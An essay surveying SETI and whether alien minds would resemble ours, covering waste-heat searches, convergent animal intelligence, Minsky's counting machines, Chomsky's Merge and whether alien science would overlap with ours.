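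### Heat and large structures

Astronomers can look for technosignatures that don't depend on aliens wanting to communicate. Whatever a species does with energy, nearly all of it ends up as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for the heat of structures that surround a star and capture its light. Such a structure would heat up until it radiated as much power as it absorbed. A complete shell around a star like the Sun, at about 1.7 times the Earth's distance, would settle at around 300 kelvin (27°C). It would block the star's visible light and glow in the infrared, most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres.

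Kardashev preferred to look for the infrared glow of large structures, and accused those who searched the nearest stars for civilisations like ours of "Terrestrial Chauvinism". He considered the chance of finding a civilisation at our own stage of development close to zero. One possible target he described was a spinning disc that could use the power of an entire galaxy, about 39 light years in radius and 860 metres thick at the centre. Interstellar dust also glows in the infrared, but its grains are smaller than the waves they emit, so its spectrum falls away more steeply at long wavelengths than that of a large structure. This difference would help astronomers to tell the two apart.

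Kardashev's own expectations were still very human. He assumed that civilisations have no inner limits on the scale of their activities, because they will always face problems that demand more. He supported this with something like a mathematical induction, in which someone can always say how to use twice as much mass and power as a civilisation already uses. At best this shows that a civilisation could keep growing, not that it would want to. Kardashev also gave a subjective probability of 60% to a future in which civilisations from across billions of light years gather in one compact place. He called this the "Urbanization Hypothesis", and it resembles the growth of cities on Earth on a much larger scale.

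A search for waste heat doesn't depend on aliens wanting to be found, sharing a code with us or taking any interest in us. It does require that some species use energy on an enormous scale for a long time. A species that learned to do more with less energy, or was content with what it had, would go unnoticed. Djorgovski hopes to reduce human bias further by having machine-learning programs look for oddities in large sky surveys. These programs would probably find things nobody had thought to look for, but most would be strange natural objects, and someone would still have to decide what counted as a sign of technology.

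### If the aliens are machines

The cosmologist Martin Rees argues in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015) that any aliens we detect will probably be artificial. Our technological civilisation is a few centuries old, and in another century or two machines may overtake us and then last for billions of years. Life around an older star could have had a billion years' head start. If biological engineers last for 1,000 years and their machines for a billion, someone who looks at a random moment will find the engineers about one time in a million. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute argues that, since people developed AI so soon after radio, any aliens we hear from probably have it too. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, calls a cosmos in which most intelligence has become artificial the "postbiological universe".

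Rees drops the assumption that other minds share our biology, along with several others. The alien might be a single intelligence with no society. Any signal we detected could be a by-product of its activity, or even a malfunction. If it did send messages, they might be so well compressed that they looked like noise to us, because compression removes the regularities a listener would look for, such as prime numbers.

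But Rees and Shostak reach this conclusion by assuming that other technological species follow our path, including a part of it that we haven't reached yet. Progress in AI since 2015 makes the forecast more believable for our species, but we are still the only example we have. Another species might build radios and never want thinking machines, or might build thinking machines and keep them simple.

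Charbonneau thinks SETI researchers have projected their own worries onto aliens. When Drake presented his equation in 1961, the nuclear arms race was nearing its height, and he and his colleagues worried about how long civilisations survive. At a US–Soviet conference ten years later, one astronomer proposed setting off the two countries' combined nuclear arsenals in space as a greeting. Now that people worry about pollution and AI, some astronomers propose to look for industrial pollutants in the atmospheres of other planets, and others expect to find machines. These parallels don't show that the ideas are wrong, and Charbonneau doesn't dismiss SETI because of them. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky wrote in 1965 that artificial beings might bring a civilisation to a fatal crisis, so the idea isn't just a product of recent news. But if ideas about aliens change with our own worries,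 agreement among many experts on one of them is weak evidence that it is true.

### What silence can show

A modern survey covers between 1,000 and 10,000 targets, according to Centauri Dreams. If a fraction F of stars have a signal that the survey would detect, the chance of finding nothing among n stars is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 10,000 stars, this chance drops to 5% when F is about 0.03%, so after an empty survey astronomers could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such stars have a signal of that kind. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, up to about 30 million could still have one.

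F also depends on both how many stars have a technological species and how likely such a species is to be sending that signal our way while we listen. If that likelihood were 1 in 10,000, the survey would have a 37% chance of finding nothing even if every star had a technological species. Astronomers have also tried only a few of the possible frequencies, times and signal strengths. According to Discover's *How the Kardashev Scale Could Help Us Find Life on Other Planets*, Wright estimated in 2018 that what they had searched was like a hot tub of water compared with all the Earth's oceans.

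Silence is also consistent with competing theories. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* predicts that conventional radio searches will find nothing, because advanced species move outwards through the Galaxy and don't waste resources on messages to planets that may never develop technology. People who think we are alone also predict that these searches will find nothing, so we can't use further silence to decide which theory is right.

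The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that other civilisations would have colonised the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth", and that since they aren't here, they don't exist. Wright and Oman-Reagan note that Hart's "we" leaves out the colonised. The absence of visitors is still puzzling given the timescales involved. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) gives estimates of 1 to 100 million years for crossing and settling the Galaxy, while the typical Earth-like planet is nearly 2 billion years older than ours. He concludes that at least one of the premises that make the silence surprising must be false. These premises include the Copernican principle and gradualism, which he traces to Lyell.

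Another of his premises is that a good explanation of the silence shouldn't need many separate causes that happen to have the same effect. One burst of gamma rays could set back life across much of the Galaxy. But if the explanation is that every civilisation destroys itself, or that none of them cares to travel, the same thing has to happen independently on every world. Wright and Oman-Reagan call this second sort of explanation the "monocultural fallacy", because it treats each species as a single culture that never changes. People who explain the silence this way assume more uniformity than the radio astronomers do, since they need every species to behave alike.

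Searches for heat give firmer evidence about whether civilisations expand. Ćirković notes that astronomers have looked at a huge number of galaxies and found no civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy. This counts against the idea that civilisations usually expand until something physical stops them, whatever their reasons for expanding.

The failure of our radio searches to find anything does not show that other minds are unlike ours. If the Galaxy were full of species exactly like us, the searches would probably still have found nothing, because most of those species would be listening too. People listen far more than they transmit. Nobody on Earth runs a beacon of 10¹⁵ watts, and the best-known message sent to the stars, from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, lasted about three minutes.

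## Does evolution on Earth show that minds converge?

Humans are the only technological species anyone has observed, but crows, dolphins and octopuses also solve difficult problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them could do so. Mussini (2023) points out in *Children of time* that evidence from other lineages avoids the selection effect that weakens the human example. Crows are therefore evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, provided that their intelligence evolved independently of ours.

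### Has life been getting smarter?

In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) examines the idea that life tends to evolve towards human-like intelligence, by which he means the ability to build radio telescopes. He calls this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which other apes learn to speak when a nuclear war leaves humans unable to. On this view there is an "intelligence niche", and if one species leaves it, another will fill it.

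Lineweaver asked Frank Drake for the best evidence that intelligence evolves repeatedly. Drake answered that the fossil record shows brains steadily improving in all varieties of animals. The main data came from Harry Jerison, who measured living and fossil skulls and calculated each animal's encephalisation quotient (EQ), its brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. An average living mammal scores 1 and a human about 8. Jerison's graph of the past 200 million years seems to show a general rise in EQ.

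Lineweaver objects that people study relative brain size because it is the trait in which humans are extreme. Any trait that is extreme today was probably less extreme in the past, so its history will look like a trend. He draws the same graph for relative nose length, and it appears to show an evolutionary trend towards the elephant. On Jerison's graph, most of the lineages that split from ours, including those of monkeys and apes, kept roughly the same EQ afterwards.

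This rules out any argument from our own ancestry, but relative brain size now appears to have grown more in the other lineages than previously thought. Mussini cites fossil evidence that the monkeys of the Americas and the group containing African and Asian monkeys and apes both began with a score of about 1 on a version of EQ adjusted for ancestry. Some members of each group later passed 3 independently. Dolphins now have an EQ of 4 or 5, though their early whale ancestors were well below the mammalian average. Larger brains therefore evolved several times, even if most animals did well without them.

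### How separate are the separate lineages?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris makes the case for convergence in *Life's Solution* (2003), whose subtitle is *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. He collected many examples of unrelated animals arriving at the same design. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, and both marsupials and placental cats produced sabre-toothed hunters. If only a few designs work well, evolution should keep finding them, and Conway Morris thinks human-like intelligence is one of them. (The universe is lonely, on his view, because suitable planets are rare.)

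Lineweaver replies that these lineages were never very independent. The animals that evolved eyes separately diverged about 500 million years ago, after sharing ancestors for some 3,500 million years. They inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and many of the same genes for building a head. Humans and dolphins separated only about 85 million years ago, when their common ancestor already had a small brain and genes that could make it larger. The growth of the brain in both lineages may show only that mammals inherited a brain that could be enlarged. Aliens would not have inherited that brain, so Lineweaver thinks we can't extend the pattern to them. Djorgovski adds that convergence on Earth took place in a shared environment, which must also have influenced the result.

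Lineweaver is right that shared ancestry limits what we can conclude, but the percentage of history that two lineages shared is a poor measure of the limit, because it includes billions of years when their ancestors were single cells without brains. We need to know what the last common ancestor already had, because a comparison can only test what evolved after the split. We can compare humans with dolphins to study how an existing brain enlarges, birds with mammals to study the circuits of the forebrain, and octopuses with mammals to study complex brains in general. We can't learn whether a mind needs neurons by comparing any of these animals, because they all inherited neurons.

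### Crows, parrots and apes

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, while corvids (the crow family) and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams. Yet Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) argue in *Why birds are smart* that these birds match great apes in complex cognition. Ravens, for example, turned down a small reward in favor of a tool or token that they could use to get a larger one the next day. On a set of tests developed for primates, ravens did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans except in spatial skills. Two reviews, one of eight kinds of ability and the other of 28, found that corvids and parrots perform about as well as non-human primates overall. Tests designed around primates could still miss abilities that only birds have.

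Birds also seem to solve these problems in similar ways. Pigeons, like monkeys, follow Weber's law when they compare quantities, meaning the ratio matters more than the difference, so 10 and 20 are about as easy to tell apart as 5 and 10. Young corvids go through the same stages as human children in learning that a hidden object still exists, and they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method than shared successes are, because any method that works will give the right answer.

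Birds fit this ability into a small head partly by packing about twice as many neurons into each unit of volume as primates do. A raven still has only 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex, compared with 7.4 billion in a chimpanzee. Güntürkün and colleagues think how the neurons are organised matters too.

### Did bird and mammal circuits evolve separately?

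The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals have since evolved a neocortex with six layers of neurons, while much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters with no obvious layers. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over how the two are related. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a region of the bird brain, contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

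Three studies published in Science in February 2025 addressed this dispute. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons in a sensory circuit receives signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. The researchers injected chick embryos on day 4, 6 or 8 with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled, using five to nine chicks per comparison. The neurons that receive signals form first in the chick DVR but after other neurons in the mouse cortex.

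Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in 3,131 chick cells and 13,630 mouse cells from early in development. The inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, were very similar in the two species. But the excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the circuit, had developed differently. They conclude that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately and converged on a similar arrangement.

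Their conclusion depends on their stated assumption that an inherited circuit must still develop in the same way. Some biologists instead look for matching cell types, regardless of where in the embryo the cells began. The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Neurons in two different regions of the bird pallium became more alike in gene activity late in development, so a cell's starting place doesn't always determine what it becomes.

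In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control genes in different cells. They found that some excitatory neurons in birds resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, which suggests some common inheritance.

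When Quanta Magazine asked who had been right, one expert sided with Puelles, while Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first study, said both were right. Birds and mammals inherited many of the same genes and inhibitory cells, as Lineweaver would expect, but probably evolved the full circuit separately. That is a bigger change than adjusting the size of an inherited organ, so it is better evidence for convergence than the large brains of dolphins.

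### The octopus

Octopuses are a harder test, because their last common ancestor with us lived around 600 million years ago and, according to Mussini, probably had no brain. Roughly two-thirds of an octopus's about 500 million neurons are in its arms. If experimenters cut an arm's connection to the brain and stimulate the arm, it can still extend in much the usual way. The arms therefore control many details of movement that a vertebrate's brain and spinal cord would handle.

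Octopuses solve puzzles and find their way by memory, and one species carries shells to use later as shelter. Their relatives the cuttlefish can distinguish larger quantities from smaller ones, and will turn down food to get something better later, as ravens do. So similar abilities evolved in animals with very different nervous systems. The octopus is good evidence that a clever animal does not need a vertebrate kind of brain, which looking only at crows and apes could not show.

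Lineweaver argues that evolution does not converge on human-like intelligence, because the octopus lineage has had 600 million years to build a radio telescope and hasn't. He makes the same point about dolphins, which have had large brains for some 20 million years. Mussini replies that octopuses weren't clever for most of that time. The nautilus, a distant relative that keeps its shell, has a much simpler brain, and the most complex octopus brains probably evolved within the last 100 million years or so. This reply doesn't apply to dolphins, though a large brain may do little to help an animal build a telescope if it lives underwater and has no hands.

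### Would aliens search and feel disgust as we do?

*The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Todd and Miller, 2017) argues that even unrelated minds might become alike if they had to solve the same problems. Its best example is the search for food. Plants and animals usually reproduce close to where they live, so food tends to come in patches. A forager must decide when to leave a patch that is running out.

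Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and the next bush is two minutes' walk away. An animal that leaves each bush after one minute gets 10 berries every three minutes, or 3.3 a minute. Leaving after two minutes gives 16 in four minutes, or 4 a minute, and leaving after three gives 19 in five, or 3.8. Two minutes is best, because the third minute would yield only 3 berries when the animal can average 4 by moving on. If the walk took eight minutes, staying for three would be best. The general rule, which biologists call the marginal value theorem, is that an animal does best to leave a patch when its current yield falls below the average for the whole area, including travel time.

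People come close to this rule in a computer game about fishing in a series of ponds, and they also seem to follow it when searching their memory. When asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes, people typically list several big cats, then switch to pets or seafood when they run out of cats. In another experiment, people who had stayed longer in each patch of a spatial game also stayed longer with each set of letters in a word puzzle. Todd and Miller take this as a sign that the mental machinery people use to search for ideas evolved from the machinery for finding food.

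The theorem doesn't depend on DNA or neurons, so it is a good reason to expect aliens that forage to behave roughly as if they followed the rule. But an animal can follow it by many methods, including giving up after a fixed time without finding anything. And if evolved minds are built from reused parts, as Todd and Miller argue, aliens with different ancestors would have different parts to reuse. So their argument supports expecting similar behaviour more than similar inner workings.

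Todd and Miller also expect aliens to feel disgust, because parasites would evolve wherever life did. They suggest that disgust at infection could extend to certain mates, to cheating and even to bad ideas, as it may have in humans. Aliens would probably avoid infection in some way, but each of these extensions is less certain, and avoiding a parasite doesn't require feeling anything about it. Todd and Miller limit their argument to naturally evolved minds and accept that engineered minds may not follow these patterns.

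### Why is there only one technological species?

*Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* (Dornhaus, 2026) distinguishes problem-solving from human-like intelligence. Problem-solving evolves when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A cactus bee that feeds from one kind of flower can rely on inborn behaviour, while a bumblebee that visits many kinds loses time to learning but can live in more places. Dornhaus expects life elsewhere to face similar trade-offs and therefore to include good problem-solvers. Human-like intelligence adds an exceptional capacity for abstract thought, open-ended language and cooperation in large groups, and on Earth only humans have the full combination.

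Dornhaus infers that this combination is improbable because it evolved in perhaps one of 10 million species and appeared only within the last 250,000 years. But those species are not independent trials. If the first species to develop technology prevents others from doing so, a planet will have only one technological species, however many could have become one. The late date is also weak evidence, because any species that asks this question early in its technological history will find that its own kind of intelligence is recent.

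Lineweaver doubts that human-like intelligence is a general category, because it has only one known member. But insects were the only flying animals for around 100 million years before pterosaurs evolved flight, and an observer then would have called flight a peculiarity of insects. He also argues that our closest relatives are on Earth, so if no species here is like us, aliens are even less likely to be. But relatedness is a poor guide to particular abilities. Bats can fly like birds, even though they are more closely related to whales.

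The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival suggests we are rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life, and Carter saw no reason why evolution should normally take about as long to produce beings like us as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we would expect to be on a younger planet. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, and that we are one of the rare cases in which it happened soon enough.

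In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that the Earth may have caused the delay. If complex animals could not live here until surface conditions changed, intelligence might have evolved fairly soon after it became possible. They also discuss an earlier warning that a trait can look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but their alternative shows that an event can happen only once, and late, without being improbable.

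Neanderthals are a possible example of a second species that disappeared. They made ornaments and composite tools, and may have had some cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits. Mussini says nobody knows whether they could have built a technological civilisation. If they could have, we would learn something about how easily an ape can become technological, but very little about how often apes evolve, because Neanderthals shared nearly all of our ancestry.

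### What evolved repeatedly, and what evolved once

Learning, navigation, tool use and some sense of quantity all evolved in several lineages. Insects use tools and learn from one another, and cockatoos in Sydney learned to open household bins, a behaviour that spread through 44 suburbs. These are the abilities we have most reason to expect in aliens with complex behaviour. A sense of quantity is also the best candidate for a shared concept, but telling 10 from 20 takes much less understanding than knowing what a prime number is.

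Only humans have open-ended cumulative culture, full language and, as far as anyone knows, pictures that represent things. New Caledonian crows may have a small amount of cumulative culture, since their tools vary between regions in ways that suggest gradual improvement on an older design. Conway Morris's position allows for this gap between humans and other animals. According to a Smithsonian Magazine article, he thinks we probably live in a "Cosmic Zoo". The article also raises the question of whether his principle of convergence should lead him to expect technological aliens too.

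Dornhaus expects any evolved creatures to care about reproducing and about gathering and defending resources, so their motives may be closer to ours than their bodies are. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, but animals can have offspring without wanting them, and people who use contraception plainly want other things. Dornhaus doesn't predict whether aliens would be conscious. Biologists have no agreed test for consciousness in animals, so they can't yet say whether it evolved once, many times or in some form before the lineages separated.

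## Do shared physics and the limits of computation force minds to be alike?

Biologists can compare only minds that evolved on one planet. Some computer scientists, linguists and physicists have instead asked what any mind, from anywhere, would have to do. All minds have limited time and materials and are subject to the same laws of nature, so perhaps only a few designs would work. A sound argument of this kind would give us background knowledge about minds that we now lack, like the knowledge of crystals that chemists relied on when they studied radium.

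### Minsky's counting machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that we could talk with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. He called his arguments for this "very weak".

The first concerns economy. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has about a quadrillion combinations (2⁵⁰). An animal that treated every combination as new would never meet the same situation twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. It has to group features into objects that stay much the same while other things change. Minsky therefore thought aliens would need the concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage their time. He also expected them to plan, remember similar problems, and break hard problems into easier ones.

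This is a good reason to think that any mind that learns must group things somehow. But we can't infer from it which groups the mind will use. Every mind has limits, but their size may vary greatly. About 5,500 positions can arise in noughts and crosses. A person plays by thinking a move or two ahead, but a mind with a better memory could store the best move for every position and never plan. Minsky applied the argument only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still worry about survival and control of their surroundings.

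His second argument rests on what he called the sparseness principle: when two simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once tried to run every possible computer program, starting with the simplest. They used Turing machines, imaginary computers that follow a list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. They didn't get very far, because the number of machines grows very quickly with the number of rules. One common version of the design has 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three.

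Some of the first few thousand machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky called these A-machines and regarded them as the beginnings of arithmetic. He thought a machine that counted in a really different way would be so much more complicated that any growing mind would find the A-machines first.

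Minsky explained the pattern by the scarcity of small sets of rules. There are only 2,046 strings of one to ten binary digits, so at most 2,046 programs can be that short, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible results that are 1,000 binary digits long. Hardly any of them can come from such a short program, and altering one that does will almost certainly produce a result that needs a longer program. In his view, this is why nobody can remove the number 4 from arithmetic and leave the rest unchanged. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and once we have made everything else consistent, we have only renamed the numbers.

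Minsky went too far when he concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". Changing one digit of a program's 1,000-digit result adds only about ten binary digits to the program, to record which digit to change. Clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 5 = 3, is also very simple. Minsky dismissed a similar system, in which 4 + 5 = 3, as useless for keeping track of real things, but such systems are what we need for hours or compass directions. So ordinary arithmetic isn't the only simple system of its kind, and a mind's preference for it also depends on what the mind has to keep track of.

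The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson made a related point on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in 2025. Minsky assumed that thinkers have separate bodies, and beings whose bodies flowed into one another might not find whole numbers natural. In Planetary Radio's *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), Whiteson gives the example of aliens made of plasma in a star's atmosphere, who might measure smoothly varying quantities and never count. They would still come across whole numbers, though, because a wave trapped in a fixed space can have one, two or three humps, but not two and a half.

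### Would evolution or training find the same programs?

Minsky argued that every evolutionary search must try simple things first. This is loosely true, since nothing as complicated as an eye appears in one step. But evolution modifies existing animals and keeps the changes that help them reproduce, rather than trying programs in order of length. AI training usually makes many small adjustments to a large network whose size the designers chose beforehand. A very short program may be hard to reach by either process.

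Simplicity also depends on the machine. Mathematicians have proved that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for any result by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for long programs, but it may exceed the length of a program with only a handful of rules, so the order of such programs from simplest to most complex could be quite different for a brain and a Turing machine. Minsky accepted that we can't identify simple ideas by introspection. He wrote that standing on two feet feels easy to us because complicated machinery in our brains does the work.

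Animals on Earth provide a rough test of Minsky's argument, and the results don't support it. The approximate sense of quantity that pigeons share with monkeys can't be an A-machine, because it blurs neighbouring numbers such as 19 and 20. Even humans seem to need a lot of teaching to count exactly. Whiteson told Carroll about a two-year-old who counted four apples and kept going to eight, because she hadn't grasped that each apple gets only one number.

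Minsky also mentions AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that discovered many principles of arithmetic during an evolutionary search. But Lenat gave AM elementary mathematical ideas and rules for judging what was interesting, so it began much closer to human mathematics than an alien would.

Aliens who build radio transmitters probably can count. The best evidence is the transmitter, because it is hard to see how anyone would design one without exact measurement. Minsky's experiment also shows that one kind of search finds counting easily. It doesn't show that a mind must use an A-machine to count, or even that an A-machine has the concept of number. A tree that grows one ring a year also repeatedly makes something one unit longer, but it has no concept of number.

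### Could Martian grammar be like ours?

In *Rethinking universality*, Watumull and Chomsky (2020) extend Minsky's reasoning to language. They believe that the core of human grammar is a single operation called Merge, which takes two objects, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y} without changing either. Merge can join "read" and "books" to make {read, books}, then join "will" to that to make {will, {read, books}}, and so on without limit. It can also join part of a structure to the whole, as when the "what" in "you will read what" moves to the front in "what will you read". These are the only two ways Merge can apply, because the second object is either outside the first or already part of it.

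A set has no first or second member, so on this theory the structures of grammar have no word order. Speakers have to put words in order because they can't say two at once. This would explain why grammatical rules depend on how phrases fit together and not on which word comes first. To turn "birds that can sing can fly" into a question, we move the second "can", not the first, and ask "can birds that can sing fly?" Watumull and Chomsky take this dependence on structure to be universal in human languages.

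Their economy thesis is that language gets the greatest power from the simplest means. If so, Merge should be easy to find, as Minsky's counting machines were, and they point out that counting can be reduced to a form of Merge. If we start with one item and keep joining it to the latest result, each result is one layer deeper than the last, and the layers can stand for numbers. They conclude that an evolutionary search through simple computations would plausibly find something like Merge on any planet, and that "the Martian language might not be so different from human language after all". The Martian language could still have its own vocabulary, sounds and word order, as each human language does.

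Chomsky used to think otherwise. In *Things No Amount of Learning Can Teach*, an interview for Omni magazine (Chomsky and Gliedman, 1983), he said that people couldn't learn an alien language in the normal way if it broke the rules of universal grammar, the inborn principles that he believes all human languages share. Linguists would have to study it slowly, over generations, as physicists study nature. (The text on Chomsky's website describes such a language as "highly unlikely", but Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I* quotes the same sentence with "highly likely". The second version fits his reasoning better, since he had just mentioned the myriad ways of organising a language.) In 2000 he still wrote that "Martian could be different".

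Universe Today explains the change by comparing language with eyes. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved very similar eyes because the laws of optics allow only one good way to make a sharp-sighted eye of that size. In 1983 universal grammar looked like an arbitrary set of rules that happened to evolve in humans, and Martians would presumably have a different set. If universal grammar comes down to one very simple operation, it looks more like the eye, something that separate lineages could evolve independently.

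There are three difficulties with this. First, all the evidence about languages comes from one species. Watumull and Chomsky say that the human language faculty hasn't changed significantly since our ancestors left Africa some 50,000 years ago. So if every human language uses Merge, people may have inherited it from those ancestors, and we couldn't learn whether Martians had it too by studying another few thousand human languages.

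The history of life on Earth is also a problem for them. They think that Merge appeared recently and suddenly in humans, through some simple rewiring of the brain, and that no other animal has it. But if Merge is so easy to find, evolution should have found it more than once in the hundreds of millions of years that animals have had brains. They could reply that Merge is useless to an animal without rich concepts to combine, or that the rewiring was improbable even though the operation is simple. Either reply might be right, but then aliens might lack Merge for the same reason that other animals on Earth do.

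Evolution may not produce the simplest system, because it often keeps something that works and builds on it. Watumull and Chomsky mostly present their conclusion as what would follow if language is optimal, and they accept that many features of real languages still don't fit that idea. Other linguists are more cautious. At the symposium that Universe Today describes, Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels suspected that alien languages would build larger meanings out of smaller units, but noted that some linguists doubt whether even all human languages have nouns and verbs.

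Watumull and Chomsky also claimed that AI systems trained on patterns in data would "never be genuinely intelligent". Since then, large language models have learned to handle nested clauses fluently, although nobody built Merge into them. We can't tell from their fluency alone whether training led them to something equivalent. If it did, that would support the idea that Merge is easy to find. If they manage without it, that would show that a system can have this ability with different inner workings.

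The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar disagreed at the symposium, arguing that creatures with different senses and brains would not develop similar scientific theories, or even similar mathematics. Different senses are a reason to expect different starting points, but people discovered radio waves without being able to sense them.

### One world, one science

Carl Sagan thought that a message between civilisations could rely on what both sides share, "the universe around us, science and mathematics". The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this kind of reasoning the "one world, one science" argument. It has three steps:

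1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. Human and alien science will therefore have some content in common.
3. This shared content will give the two sides something to talk about, so they will be able to communicate.

Scientists have excellent evidence for the first step, that the same physical laws apply everywhere. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, Whiteson gives the example of the second law of thermodynamics, which nineteenth-century scientists worked out with primitive engines and flasks of gas. The law also holds when black holes merge more than a billion light years away. But this evidence supports only Newton's claim that the same laws apply everywhere, which Whiteson distinguishes from Sagan's further claim that everyone must discover them.

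In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, Rescher (1987) denies the second step. He holds that science is a joint product of nature and whoever investigates it, so alien science would deal with the same world but differ in its subjects, concepts and ways of expressing results. Similarly, a road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate yet share almost nothing but the outline. Rescher still treats science as an account of a real world, which it can get wrong, just as either map can be wrong about the county.

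The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel defends the second step in an interview with Whiteson, *Why aliens might not “speak physics” the same way we do*. Siegel expects aliens to describe nature in their own way but to end up with equivalent laws. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger, for example, wrote quantum mechanics in forms that looked different but give the same predictions. Whiteson replies that more than one curve always fits a finite set of measurements, so rival theories can fit the same data. But most rival curves predict different values for the next measurement, and scientists can discard the ones that fail. Whiteson himself doubts that aliens could match our most precise predictions with a theory that nobody could translate into ours.

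Whiteson has a better argument about theories that apply only in certain conditions. Engineers describe flowing water with the Navier–Stokes equations, which leave out atoms and don't apply once the water freezes. Aliens with no interest in fluids would have no reason to develop these equations. Whiteson thinks all our present theories, including particle physics, may be limited in this way, so two species could both have excellent physics but have studied different parts of nature. Carroll is more inclined to expect overlap. Pressure and velocity summarise the behaviour of countless particles in a way that yields usable equations, and most other summaries would not. This resembles Minsky's sparseness principle applied to nature, and it seems stronger there because physicists can check which summaries work without knowing anything about aliens.

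Whiteson also cites *Science Without Numbers* to suggest that aliens might do physics without numbers. In it, the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Newton's theory of gravity using comparisons instead, such as one distance being longer than another. But Field's comparisons must obey rules that give space the same structure as a system of numbered coordinates. Someone who used numbers could translate the theory, so the example supports Siegel at least as much as Whiteson.

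### Would we have anything to talk about?

The philosopher André Kukla grants that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and even that aliens might share our concepts, but argues that Sagan's conclusion still doesn't follow. The blog post *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016) sets out his reasoning. Neither species will know every scientific truth, so the truths each knows may not overlap at all. Kukla calls this the selection problem. If we have no idea how likely it is that our sciences don't overlap, we can't be confident that they do. According to *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, the Soviet astronomer Gindilis called sciences with no overlap "nonintersecting systems of knowledge".

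The chance that two species share any scientific knowledge depends on how many truths there are to find. Suppose there are a million, and each species has found 10,000 of them at random. Each of our truths has a 1 in 100 chance of being among theirs, so we should expect about 100 in common, and the chance of having none is negligible. But if there are a billion truths, the expected number falls to 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance of having none. Nobody knows how many truths there are, or how to count them, so Kukla is right that we can't get a probability of overlap just from the fact that the laws are universal.

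Discoveries aren't random, though. A species that sends radio signals between stars has presumably had to deal with electricity, magnetism and the properties of metals. Kukla answers that animals might evolve radio organs and use them without knowing any physics. That might work over short distances, but no animal could plausibly supply the 450 megawatts that a signal from 1,000 light years away might need. He also objects that we have no reason to suppose aliens use radio. That objection applies to claims about all intelligent aliens, but Sagan was concerned only with those whose signals we receive.

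In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner ask how we know that aliens with advanced technology want to understand the universe. *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Johnston 2025) recounts an example from their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), in which blacksmiths made impressive swords without knowing anything about the microscopic structure of metal. The example is good but limited, because smiths could learn from a ruined sword by the end of the day, whereas someone who aims a transmitter at a distant star by trial and error may wait centuries to find out whether it worked. Carroll similarly finds it hard to imagine anyone getting a rocket to the Moon without a theory of gravity.

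Even shared science may not be enough for the third step. The plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft show a hydrogen atom, which their designers used to define units of length and time. Whiteson told Carroll that he showed the design to graduate students who hadn't seen it before. They spent an hour on it and made no progress, although they had grown up in the same culture as its designers. The test was informal, and a civilisation could spend years on the problem, but it shows that two people can know the same physics and still not recognise it in each other's drawings.

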